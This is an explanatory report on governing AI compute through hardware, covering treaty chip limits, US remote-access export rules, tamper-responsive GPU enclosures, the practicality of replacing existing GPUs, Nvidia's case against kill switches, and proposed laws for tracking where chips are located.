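Some proposals would move only the larger groups of AI chips into supervised buildings and leave home GPUs alone. The best known is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI.

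Under the draft, countries would have to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth roughly half a million dollars, in a declared facility and let inspectors monitor it. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to declare runs above 10²² operations and accept monitoring.

At the rate in Heim and colleagues' estimate, 16 H100s would take more than nine years to do 10²⁴ operations, so a group that stayed just below the chip limit could not realistically break the training ban. It could reach 10²² in about five weeks. It could also run very large trained models, because 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for 640 billion weights at two bytes each. The chip limit therefore restricts training much more than use. Controlling who holds the chips also does not control what a permitted AI system does on them.

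Inspectors can only monitor clusters they know about. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose mechanisms mostly come from earlier work by MIRI researchers, add a worldwide chip registry, records of each change of owner and identity checks on buyers. According to Ansari, infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. That should work for a large data centre, but a small cluster would probably be harder to detect, because 16 H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, not much more than an electric shower.

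### US law on remote access

The US has treated renting as a gap in its export controls. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies worked on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one abroad. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The operator there bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

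On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control remote access as it controls exports. The Senate had not passed it when NDTV Profit published *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, which reports that Nvidia would stop selling to buyers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms.

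In mid-November 2026 the bureau went ahead without the Act, issuing a rule that it said would keep companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China or certain other countries more computing power than a total performance score of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, which could do 10²⁴ operations in about 72 days.

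The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres that share work, so a customer can't stay under the limit by spreading a job across them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also covers a permitted customer who trains or provides models for a restricted company. If a data centre won't supply enough information about its customers, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, or until mid-February 2027 if the rule took effect on 19 November as planned.

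The operator still has to know something about what the customer is running. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but the exemption doesn't cover any system that generates new content. A data centre relying on it therefore has to be sure its customer isn't running a chatbot on the same chips.

The rule may not survive in full. The law firm WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law authorises every part of it (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The firm notes that the bureau used to tell companies that its regulations did not cover such services, and had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

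Congress may restrict Chinese AI firms' remote use of advanced chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, which contains such restrictions, to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

The limits in these schemes differ enormously:

| Scheme | Limit, in H100s | What happens above it | Status |
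|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | About 100,000, with fast links | The owner reports the cluster | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US remote-access rule | About 750, for companies from restricted countries | The supplier or data centre needs a licence | Issued in November 2026 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | The chips go to a monitored facility | Proposal |
| Ank's cloud | None: every GPU counts | The GPU goes to a data centre | Forum sketch |

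### When everyone depends on the same operator

If one operator ran all GPUs, its failure could stop every game, hospital scanner and weather model that relied on them at the same time, whereas a broken home GPU affects one person. In October 2025 a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud disrupted banks, games and messaging services in many countries for much of a day. Those customers had the option of using other providers, which they would not have with a single operator.

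Keeping all GPUs in data centres would also make a break-in more damaging. Ank gave Google Docs as an example of a secure cloud service, but other cloud services have been breached. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. Heim and colleagues thought good providers could protect AI developers from most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not from state-backed groups. An attacker who took over a universal GPU cloud would control the world's largest AI computer, which is close to the disaster ank wanted to prevent.

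The operator, or a government with power over it, could also abuse its position. Heim and colleagues cite Microsoft's figures for 2022, when the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to demand access to at least 42,000 accounts. They also mention a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to help the intelligence services. Ank hoped to avoid this by putting international scientists in charge, but the servers would still be in some country, whose police could enter the building.

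Having several independent operators would limit the damage from any one failure and let customers leave an operator that treated them badly. But customers could also split their work among operators, and supervisors would again have to piece together who was doing what. A single operator would have every account in one place. Competing operators could share records as a compromise, though a shared database of everyone's computing would be a target for theft.

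## Can a GPU detect tampering and disable itself?

Data centres protect their GPUs with guards and locked doors, but a GPU in a private home lacks that protection, and its owner may be the person who wants to open it. Ank's no-AI GPU was therefore supposed to destroy itself if someone tampered with it.

Banks already use small computers that erase their secret data when someone breaks into them. This is harder to do with a GPU, partly because it gives off so much heat and partly because every false alarm would destroy expensive hardware.

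### Resisting, recording and responding

Tamper resistance makes a device harder to break into, for example by embedding its parts in hard resin. Tamper evidence leaves a trace that an inspector can see, like the seal on a medicine bottle. Tamper response reacts to an intrusion by erasing keys or disabling the chip. O'Gara and colleagues reserve the word "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat.

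Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough to verify what an owner did in the past. Suppose a country says it trained no large models last year. If the seals on its GPUs are intact, inspectors have good reason to trust the usage records inside. But a broken seal won't deter a country that is openly breaking a promise about future use. For such promises, Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can remove the controls. A GPU that refuses AI workloads would need this too, since its purpose is to control what the owner does next.

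Tamper evidence works best against large-scale tampering, because inspectors need to check only a sample. If an owner had tampered with 1 per cent of 10,000 GPUs, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered GPU (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If they recognised only half of the altered GPUs they checked, the chance would fall to about 78 per cent.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that engineers could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to data-centre GPUs in 2 to 10 person-years. Nuclear inspectors already use such equipment, although people have reportedly defeated some older seals. Each GPU could also send a frequent "all OK" signal, and inspectors could investigate any that stopped sending it.

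### The parts of a tamper-responsive device

The usual detector is a mesh of fine wires in the walls of the casing. A circuit keeps measuring the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge), and a drill that cuts or moves a wire changes the reading. A radio transmitter and receiver can also monitor the space inside by recording how the casing and its contents reflect a signal. A probe pushed through the wall changes the reflected pattern, though Petrie and Aarne note that tests of one prototype had used only metal probes.

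Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. A light sensor detects an opened casing. A temperature sensor detects extreme cold, which makes memory chips keep their contents for longer after losing power and gives a thief time to read them. A voltage sensor detects sudden changes in the supply that could make the chip skip a security check. Designers can let several sensors trigger the response independently, so an attacker can't stop it by disabling one part.

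The sensors have to keep working when the device is unplugged, so they need a battery. Losing battery power usually triggers the tamper response too, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to run down. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using batteries in layers. If someone removed a large battery outside the casing, a smaller one inside would trigger the response after a delay, which would give technicians time to fit a replacement.

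### Security modules in banks

IBM's 4765 is a card that banks put in their servers to store cryptographic keys and check customers' PINs. If it detects tampering, it erases its keys and never works again.

The US government standard for such devices, FIPS 140, has four security levels. Roughly, level 2 requires tamper evidence, and level 3 adds a strong casing and a response when someone opens a cover. Level 4, which the 4765 reached, requires the device to detect attempts to get in from any direction and protect itself against extreme temperatures and voltages.

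In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. It is encouraging that nobody has publicly broken one, but the makers publish little about their defences, and any state that had broken one would probably keep it secret.

In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from an older IBM module, the 4758, through a flaw in its software, without opening the casing. A GPU in a perfect enclosure could fail in the same way, because a mesh of wires doesn't detect software flaws. The mesh also wouldn't detect an owner disguising a chatbot as a game.

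### An envelope without a battery

Batteries add weight, wear out and complicate shipping. In 2018 Vincent Immler and several co-authors presented B-TREPID, a research design that protects a device even when it has no power. They made a set of envelopes to test it. Immler later worked on the paper by O'Gara and colleagues.

The envelope contains a fine mesh of electrodes. Small variations in manufacturing give each mesh its own pattern of capacitances, making it a physically unclonable function (PUF). At start-up, the device measures the pattern, calculates a key from it and uses the key to decrypt its firmware. Drilling through the mesh changes the pattern, so the device calculates the wrong key and can't start.

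The readings also drift with temperature, so the device has to round them, for example into bands ten units wide. A point on the mesh that reads 34 when cold and 37 when warm then stays in the 30-to-40 band and gives the same part of the key. A hole that lowers the reading to 12 changes the key. Wider bands would make the device more reliable but could hide a smaller hole. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) studies this kind of protection mathematically.

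Calculating the key can take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, while active sensors respond in milliseconds, so the device also needs active sensing once it is running. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the same circuit could switch to monitoring after start-up and delete the key if it detected an intrusion.

A firmware leak would be more serious for a GPU. Encrypting the firmware helps only while attackers have no other copy, and Petrie and Aarne point out that one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak one. Attackers could then use that copy on every GPU they opened.

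### Erasing keys or destroying circuits

People attack a bank's security module to get the secrets inside it, so erasing the secrets defeats the attack. A GPU is valuable for its computing power, which an attacker might still be able to use after its keys are erased. Designers have therefore looked for ways to damage the chip itself.

| Method | What happens to the chip | Main drawback or requirement |
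|---|---|---|
| Capacitors | Stored charge sends a damaging voltage through critical parts | Extra circuits around the chip, but no change to the chip itself |
| Antifuses | Thousands or millions of tiny links close permanently and block its circuits | The maker has to redesign the chip |
| Nanothermite | A thin reactive layer burns parts of the chip | Harder manufacturing and possible safety hazards |
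| Acid or heat-expanding material | The acid attacks the silicon, or the material shatters it | Still at the research stage |

In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues thought manufacturers could probably make the antifuse version, but left open whether an automated ion beam could quickly repair the links. Placing the antifuses deep inside the chip would make repairs harder, and spreading them across it would give the same kind of redundancy as the embedded off-switch.

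Researchers have made small circuits destroy themselves. In 2015 Xerox's research centre PARC demonstrated a chip on stressed glass that shattered on command. In 2024 a University of Vermont team presented a circuit that uses excess voltage to destroy its own electronic fingerprint. Neither device was anything like a data-centre GPU, and nobody appears to have published a test of self-destruction on one.

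### Deciding when to destroy the chip

Yonatan Cale argues in *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* that determining when a self-destruct mechanism should go off is much harder than building the mechanism.

Cale's example is a GPU that treats overheating as a sign of attack. If the air conditioning fails, every GPU in the data centre might destroy itself. Designers could require stronger signs of an attack, but this would give attackers more room to experiment.

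An attacker could also set off the mechanism on purpose. Cale imagines someone repeatedly sabotaging the air conditioning until an executive has replaced all of the GPUs five times and gives up on the anti-tamper system. A stricter detector can therefore make the scheme less secure. Petrie and colleagues' flexHEG design keeps the detection and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set them off remotely, but that wouldn't stop someone who can reach the cooling system.

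Repairs raise a similar problem. If a casing opens only with a valid key, and the part that checks the key breaks, nobody can open the casing to fix it. Cale also asks whether the protection would survive if someone stole the design, and whether anyone would build 10,000 devices knowing that their tests catch only 90 per cent of the important bugs.

### What false alarms would cost

Suppose a country has 1 million GPUs that cost $30,000 each, and that one in every 1,000 destroys itself by mistake each year. The owners would lose 1,000 GPUs a year, worth $30 million.

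That is only 0.1 per cent of the $30 billion the GPUs cost, so a large company might accept it as one more source of hardware failure. A cluster of 100,000 would lose about two GPUs a week. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could disrupt training in large clusters.

These figures assume that false alarms happen independently, but a heatwave or a faulty batch of sensors could trigger them in many GPUs at once. One incident that destroyed 10,000 GPUs would cost $300 million, as much as ten years of independent false alarms. Insurers would probably worry more about such an incident than about the average yearly loss.

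A milder response, such as only erasing the GPU's keys, would be much cheaper. If the maker could inspect and restore each GPU for $1,000, the same 1,000 false alarms would cost $1 million plus the lost working time. But a real attacker would then have an undamaged chip.

### Why a GPU is harder to enclose than a bank module

Heat is the most obvious difference. The 4765 uses about 25 watts at most, while an H100 uses about 700 and Nvidia's later B200 up to 1,200. A solid casing has to release all of that heat while still preventing physical access to the chip.

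Petrie, Aarne and colleagues worked through one case in 2024. The temperature difference across a layer of material is

ΔT = P × L ÷ (k × A)

where P is the heat in watts, L the thickness, k how well the material conducts heat, and A the area. For 700 watts passing through 2 centimetres of copper over a chip of 820 square millimetres, this gives a little over 42 degrees. With the outside at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 62 °C, which is fine for a GPU.

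But solid copper can't detect tampering, and a tamper-detecting wire mesh needs insulation. By the same formula, a plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick (k = 0.2 watts per metre per degree) would add more than 400 degrees if all the heat had to pass through it directly above the chip. A sensor layer there would need materials that conduct heat far better.

The cooling system could go inside the enclosure instead. Petrie and Aarne describe a closed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. For air cooling, they suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor would detect changes in the foam's shape.

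The fast cables that connect one GPU to another also need openings in the boundary, so the device has to encrypt the data that leaves through them. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection between its processors. Encryption protects the data from eavesdroppers, but it doesn't disable a GPU that someone opens.

An attacker might also move the chip to a different circuit board. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming cards for use in AI data centres. They suggest pairing components so that each works only with those it was paired with.

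Large clusters need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, nearly nine a day, and attributed most of the unexpected ones to hardware. If each GPU had a 5 per cent chance of needing repair in a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of going the year without a repair (0.95⁷²). The maker could include spare GPUs, which would suit Nvidia's racks better than Google's grid-like networks, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Sealing each GPU separately would simplify repairs but require many more casings.

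Finally, the protection has to survive shipping. IBM advises customers to ship the 4765 in a thermally insulated box, because extreme temperatures can set off its sensors and ruin the card. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping AI chips powered in transit, much as carriers keep food refrigerated. That is practical for a pallet going to a data centre, but less so for a gaming card that spends a year in a shop and is later sold second-hand.

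### The physical attacks of 2025

Confidential computing offers much weaker physical protection than a bank module. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes how researchers with physical access to servers defeated the protection in Intel and AMD processors in 2025, using equipment that cost about $1,000 or less. One of the attacks also undermined Nvidia's attestation. The makers generally replied that they don't claim their products can withstand this kind of physical attack.

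### Enclosures for AI chips so far

The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues mentions a flexHEG proof of concept that would cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders used ordinary parts and did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. The proof of concept and the radio-based enclosure that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in 2025 show that people have started building hardware, but neither is a finished product for a high-end GPU.

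Radio detection is still developing. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a surface whose reflections the system can change, partly to cope with harmless disturbances such as moving fans. This could help with GPUs, many of which have fans.

Other work has not gone beyond proposals. *AI Chip Enclosures*, which is undated, compares the missing technology to the seismometers that made a ban on underground nuclear tests verifiable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists tamper-proof enclosures for individual chips among the proposed ways to verify what a data centre does. Its own design puts monitoring devices on the cables that leave the building. This avoids trusting any processor inside, but still requires physical monitoring to ensure that no other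 cable leaves.

Several recent proposals protect a whole rack or building. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) combines shielded racks and double-door entrances with AI chips that protect a model even under physical attack. The standard is meant to stop thieves, so it assumes that the owner wants the protection to work. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check.

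MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* describes a design that combines cheap enclosures, sensors, radio jamming and surprise inspections at a guarded site. The author estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 per cent of the cluster's cost, but bases this on a three-week study. The design tolerates hidden leaks of a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, copying the 16-gigabyte model from the earlier examples would take nearly ten months.

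Cale also finds a guarded site more promising than a self-destructing GPU. At such a site, the GPU's protection only needs to delay a thief, technicians can open the casing for repairs, and the operator can fix mistakes later. However, someone must notice a break-in and act on it.

### Which attackers would it stop?

How much an attacker minds getting caught matters as much as their budget. O'Gara and colleagues use a classification with three groups of attackers: those who spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to hide, and those who spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. A company under domestic law usually wants to hide. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in cheating on emissions tests, as an example of what a company can attempt in secret. A state could be in either of the last two groups and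 might suddenly move from one to the other.

| Approach | Hobbyist | Company or criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper evidence | Little use at home, where nobody inspects | Strong deterrent if inspectors arrive unannounced | Useful only while the state wants to hide |
| Erasing keys | Probably enough, unless leaked firmware spreads online | Enough until someone leaks or steals the firmware | Probably not enough |
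| Disabling the chip | Probably enough | Probably enough if the response is fast and reliable | Raises the cost by an unknown amount |
| Guarded site with inspections | Keeps hobbyists away from the chips | Strong | Gives warning, but the state could seize the site |

These ratings are rough, because no one has published an attack on a finished AI-chip enclosure. Hobbyists would find a physical attack harder to copy than a software one, since they would need tools and practice and could ruin an expensive card. They would look for a software flaw first.

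Petrie and Aarne have become more pessimistic about whether enclosures can withstand attacks by states. In August 2024, they and their colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, although they found it difficult to estimate the cost for each extra device.

The cost of GPUs ruined by failed tampering would add up over a large training cluster. Suppose a state's technicians ruined half of the $30,000 GPUs they tried to open. Getting 100,000 working ones would take 200,000 GPUs, at a cost of $6 billion before paying for the laboratory. If practice raised their success rate to 95 per cent, the hardware would cost about $3.2 billion, little more than the $3 billion price of 100,000 unprotected GPUs.

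## What stands in the way of replacing the world's GPUs?

Even if GPUs that refuse AI workloads could withstand every attack, anyone who kept an older GPU could still run AI on it. Replacing the older GPUs would take years, and the people, companies and governments that own or make GPUs would have to agree to it.

### How long replacement would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate how long AI chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would need to replace older chips in frontier AI development. Changing all the leading chip designs might take 1 to 4 years. Once on sale, the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier work, an estimate based on the research institute Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer begins active work. If Nvidia had begun in December 2026, the replacement would happen between the second half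 of 2030 and late 2034.

That would miss Petrie and Aarne's own target of 2027, which they chose because companies plan to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may use them for years afterwards. They also describe two quicker routes. In the first, technicians would plug a separate guarantee processor into an existing server. Each tray in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks has eight storage-drive slots, some of which may be empty. The added processor could perhaps read the GPU's memory, though confidential computing currently blocks this, and an attacker could probably disconnect it more easily than a circuit inside the chip. The second route, new firmware, would be quicker still, but it would rely on the limited security of the chips already in use.

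Older chips matter less for frontier work over time, mainly because the total amount of computing power grows so fast, not because they break. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, the chips that provide all of it today would provide half of it next year and a sixteenth after four years, even if they all still worked. A company training the largest models could then do without them easily, but they would still run a small model as well as they do now.

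We can therefore conclude little about home GPUs from the estimate. Nvidia's GTX 1080, a gaming card from 2016, has 8 gigabytes of memory and can read 320 gigabytes a second. The eight-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, compressed to 4 gigabytes, fits on the card and could produce up to 80 tokens a second. Developers also keep improving small models, so the owner of an old card can get better AI by downloading a newer model.

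### Buying back or disabling the old cards

Nobody keeps a register of home GPUs, but sales figures allow a rough estimate. The market-research firm Jon Peddie Research counted roughly 30 to 40 million desktop graphics cards shipped a year between 2022 and 2024. At 35 million a year and an average life of six years, about 210 million would be in use. Laptops and games consoles would add many more, and nearly every smartphone has a small GPU too. Data-centre GPUs are far fewer. Another research firm, TechInsights, estimated that Nvidia shipped about 3.8 million of them in 2023.

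If shops sold only restricted cards from tomorrow and owners scrapped a sixth of the remaining old ones each year, about 23 per cent, or 49 million, would still be in use after eight years.

Ank's proposal included buying back existing GPUs and disabling them remotely. Buying 210 million desktop cards at an average of $300 each would cost $63 billion, which several rich governments could afford together. But replacing them would take six years of normal production, so many gamers would have to wait.

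A voluntary buy-back would also attract the wrong sellers. People with broken or unused cards would accept $300, while someone who wanted a private chatbot would keep their card. Its resale value would also rise as unrestricted cards became scarce. A compulsory scheme would need a way to find the owners, many of whom bought their cards second-hand.

Current GPUs apparently lack the feature needed to disable them remotely. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* reports that Nvidia told Reuters neither it nor a remote actor can disable its GPUs. Nvidia could write a driver or firmware update that disables a card, but the owner would have to install it. An owner who had heard about the update could keep the old driver, disconnect the computer from the internet, or both.

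Sony had a stronger way to make owners update when it removed Linux from the PlayStation 3, because consoles without the update lost access to online games. Owners still sued, and Sony agreed to pay $3.75 million to settle. A government that disabled 210 million working cards would face much larger claims unless it compensated their owners.

### Running AI on other chips

Even if every graphics card in the world refused AI, people could run models on other processors. A PC's main processor could run the compressed eight-billion-weight model at up to about 12 tokens a second. Some larger models run faster because they use only part of their weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from August 2025, has about 21 billion weights but uses only 3.6 billion per token. It runs on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory. At a little over 4 bits a weight, the processor reads about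 1.9 gigabytes for each token, so a PC that reads 50 gigabytes a second from memory could produce up to 26 tokens a second.

Much larger models also run without a GPU. In January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, described a $6,000 computer with no GPU, built from ordinary server parts, including two processors and 768 gigabytes of memory. It ran the full version of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights and was then one of the best open models, at 6 to 8 tokens a second. Memory prices rose sharply from late 2025, so the same computer would cost more now.

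Phones can run smaller AI models. Apple reported in 2024 that its model with three billion weights produced about 30 tokens a second on an iPhone 15 Pro. Apple's chips combine a main processor, a GPU and a separate circuit for neural networks. A rule limited to graphics cards would cover none of these, and extending it to them would mean including every new phone.

Training a large model on ordinary processors is much harder than running one. A desktop processor that does a trillion operations a second would need about 32,000 years to do the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI's draft treaty sets as its limit. GPUs that refused AI work would therefore hinder training much more than use. But Google trains its Gemini models on its own AI chips, called TPUs, which can't render video games, and Huawei makes AI chips in China. A restriction on training would have to cover those chips as well.

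Owners of unrestricted chips could also pool them. Ansari cites work showing that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. One such project, INTELLECT-1, succeeded despite the slow connections, exchanging updates only once every 38 minutes. It used H100s, and gaming cards with less memory would be much slower.

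### Twenty mechanisms and a four-point scale

Ansari's survey compares 20 proposed mechanisms for controlling AI hardware: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates them on a four-point scale based on technology readiness levels, the nine-level scale that the flexHEG memo also used:

| Rating | Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working systems or prototypes exist | Billing records, site inspections, export controls |
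| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks, chip registers, location checks in software |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, guarantee processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | An idea with no clear way to build it | Several parties jointly approving each training run |

Some mechanisms have more than one rating. Identifying jobs with a classifier, for example, counts as deployable if users cooperate and near-term if they try to disguise their work. Where other researchers disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

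Ansari's main finding is that what engineers have built doesn't match what treaties need. A national regulator can order a cloud company to hand over its billing records and punish it for lying. Rival governments can't rely on each other's companies in this way, so they need evidence from the hardware itself. Most of the mechanisms that would supply this evidence, or enforce a treaty on the chip, are in the two lowest groups. Site inspections are an exception, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

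One of these immature mechanisms is proof of training. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records which data the model used in between. An inspector repeats the training for a few of these intervals and compares the results with the saved weights. If a run has 1,000 intervals, repeating ten takes 1 per cent of the original computation. In a version for regulators, the chip's firmware would save fingerprints of the weights, so that a developer couldn't invent a training history later. Researchers still have to show that such a protocol is efficient and hard to cheat.

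The top rating for classifiers in Ansari's survey looks generous, because it rests partly on the 95 per cent figure from tests that included no non-AI jobs. None of the 20 mechanisms the survey rates is a home GPU that recognises AI workloads and refuses to run them.

Ansari also warns that the opportunity may not last. Outside China, only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States make the most advanced processors, so a few governments can impose a new design on nearly the whole market. China is investing heavily in its own factories, and experts disagree about how far behind it is. If other countries learn to make competitive chips before the new mechanisms are ready, buyers will be able to buy chips that lack them.

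### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the company's H20 export chip. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking in exported chips and claims by American experts that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was ready. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied there was one. Chinese authorities reportedly then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

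Congress had passed no tracking law at that point, but public discussion of adding controls was enough to give China a reason, or an excuse, to distrust chips that didn't have them. Governments might object much more strongly to a GPU that a foreign authority could switch off. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the host country's consent and can't shut down a reactor remotely.

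Refusing to sell unrestricted chips could also speed up the search for substitutes. Ansari describes a mathematical model of export controls in which very strict rules encourage the rival country to develop its own technology, and very loose ones allow constant evasion.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's objections in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), arguing that a built-in way to disable a GPU is a vulnerability, whoever is meant to use it. Hackers and hostile governments would look for it, and the owner couldn't remove it because it is part of the hardware. The damage could extend well beyond AI, since Nvidia's GPUs are also used in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars.

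Reber rejected a comparison between a kill switch and the software that lets people lock or erase a lost phone, because phone owners choose to use that software. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also argued that it would damage trust in American technology. He said companies should fix security flaws, as the industry did in 2018 with Spectre and Meltdown, which affected ordinary processors.

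His main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. With legal authority, investigators could combine the halves and listen to a call.

The Clipper chip sent a block of data with each call so that investigators could find the right key. The receiving chip accepted the block if a 16-bit check value matched. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try false blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts on average. The user could then make encrypted calls that investigators couldn't decode. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government dropped the plan.

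The comparison supports Reber in part. Blaze's attack let users escape Clipper's control, but it didn't let strangers listen to their calls. The same kind of attack on a GPU would be an owner forging a licence by guessing, which designers can make hopeless by using longer numbers, as Petrie's off-switch does. An off-switch also can't read anyone's data. Clipper is a better warning about trust, because many buyers didn't want a device to which the US government held a key, however carefully stored.

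### Open designs and shared keys

FlexHEG's designers want to ease fears of backdoors by publishing the guarantee processor's design. New firmware on Nvidia's chips would be harder to audit because the details of those chips are secret. The processor would also check its rules on the device, so developers could show they had complied without revealing their models.

Publishing the design addresses Reber's objection to secret controls better than his objection to control itself. Buyers who know about an off-switch can avoid it only while someone sells GPUs without one, and a law requiring the switch in every GPU would remove that choice. Publishing the design also doesn't guarantee that the factory built the same circuit, so inspectors would have to open and examine sample chips.

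Dividing the keys among several organisations would reduce the danger of a single failure. Suppose five organisations each hold a key and a licence needs three signatures. If each organisation has a 5 per cent chance of having its key stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least three keys that year is about 0.12 per cent. In practice, the thefts might not be independent, because the organisations could all store their keys in the same type of hardware. They could also all be subject to the same government, as the two agencies in the Clipper scheme were.

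With licences that expire, the number of signatures required also determines how many organisations it takes to switch the GPUs off. If a licence needs three of five signatures, any three organisations can stop every GPU by refusing to sign. If it needs all five, a thief must steal five keys, but any one organisation can stop every GPU. Requiring only two would make a shutdown harder but theft easier. Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs and lists unsolved questions, including what should happen when one party doesn't reply.

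### Location checks in December 2026

The controls closest to becoming law or normal business practice concern where chips are, not what they run. The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported advanced AI chips have gone to a forbidden country.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic inspections at the buyer's site would also count, so the Commerce Department could apply the act without requiring any change to the chip. The department would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before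 an inspection unless it came at random or at very short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, the congressman who plans a separate licensing bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

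According to Eastland, who cites unnamed sources, the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the same defence package as the AI Overwatch Act. Congress had not yet voted on the package, but it has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

Nvidia has meanwhile expanded its own location checks. In November 2026 it reportedly started requiring cloud companies in South-East Asia to use its fleet-monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, if they wanted official partner status, which brings better access to scarce chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The wider requirement for GPU rental companies outside the US followed on 30 November, when Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as a single large training cluster contains.

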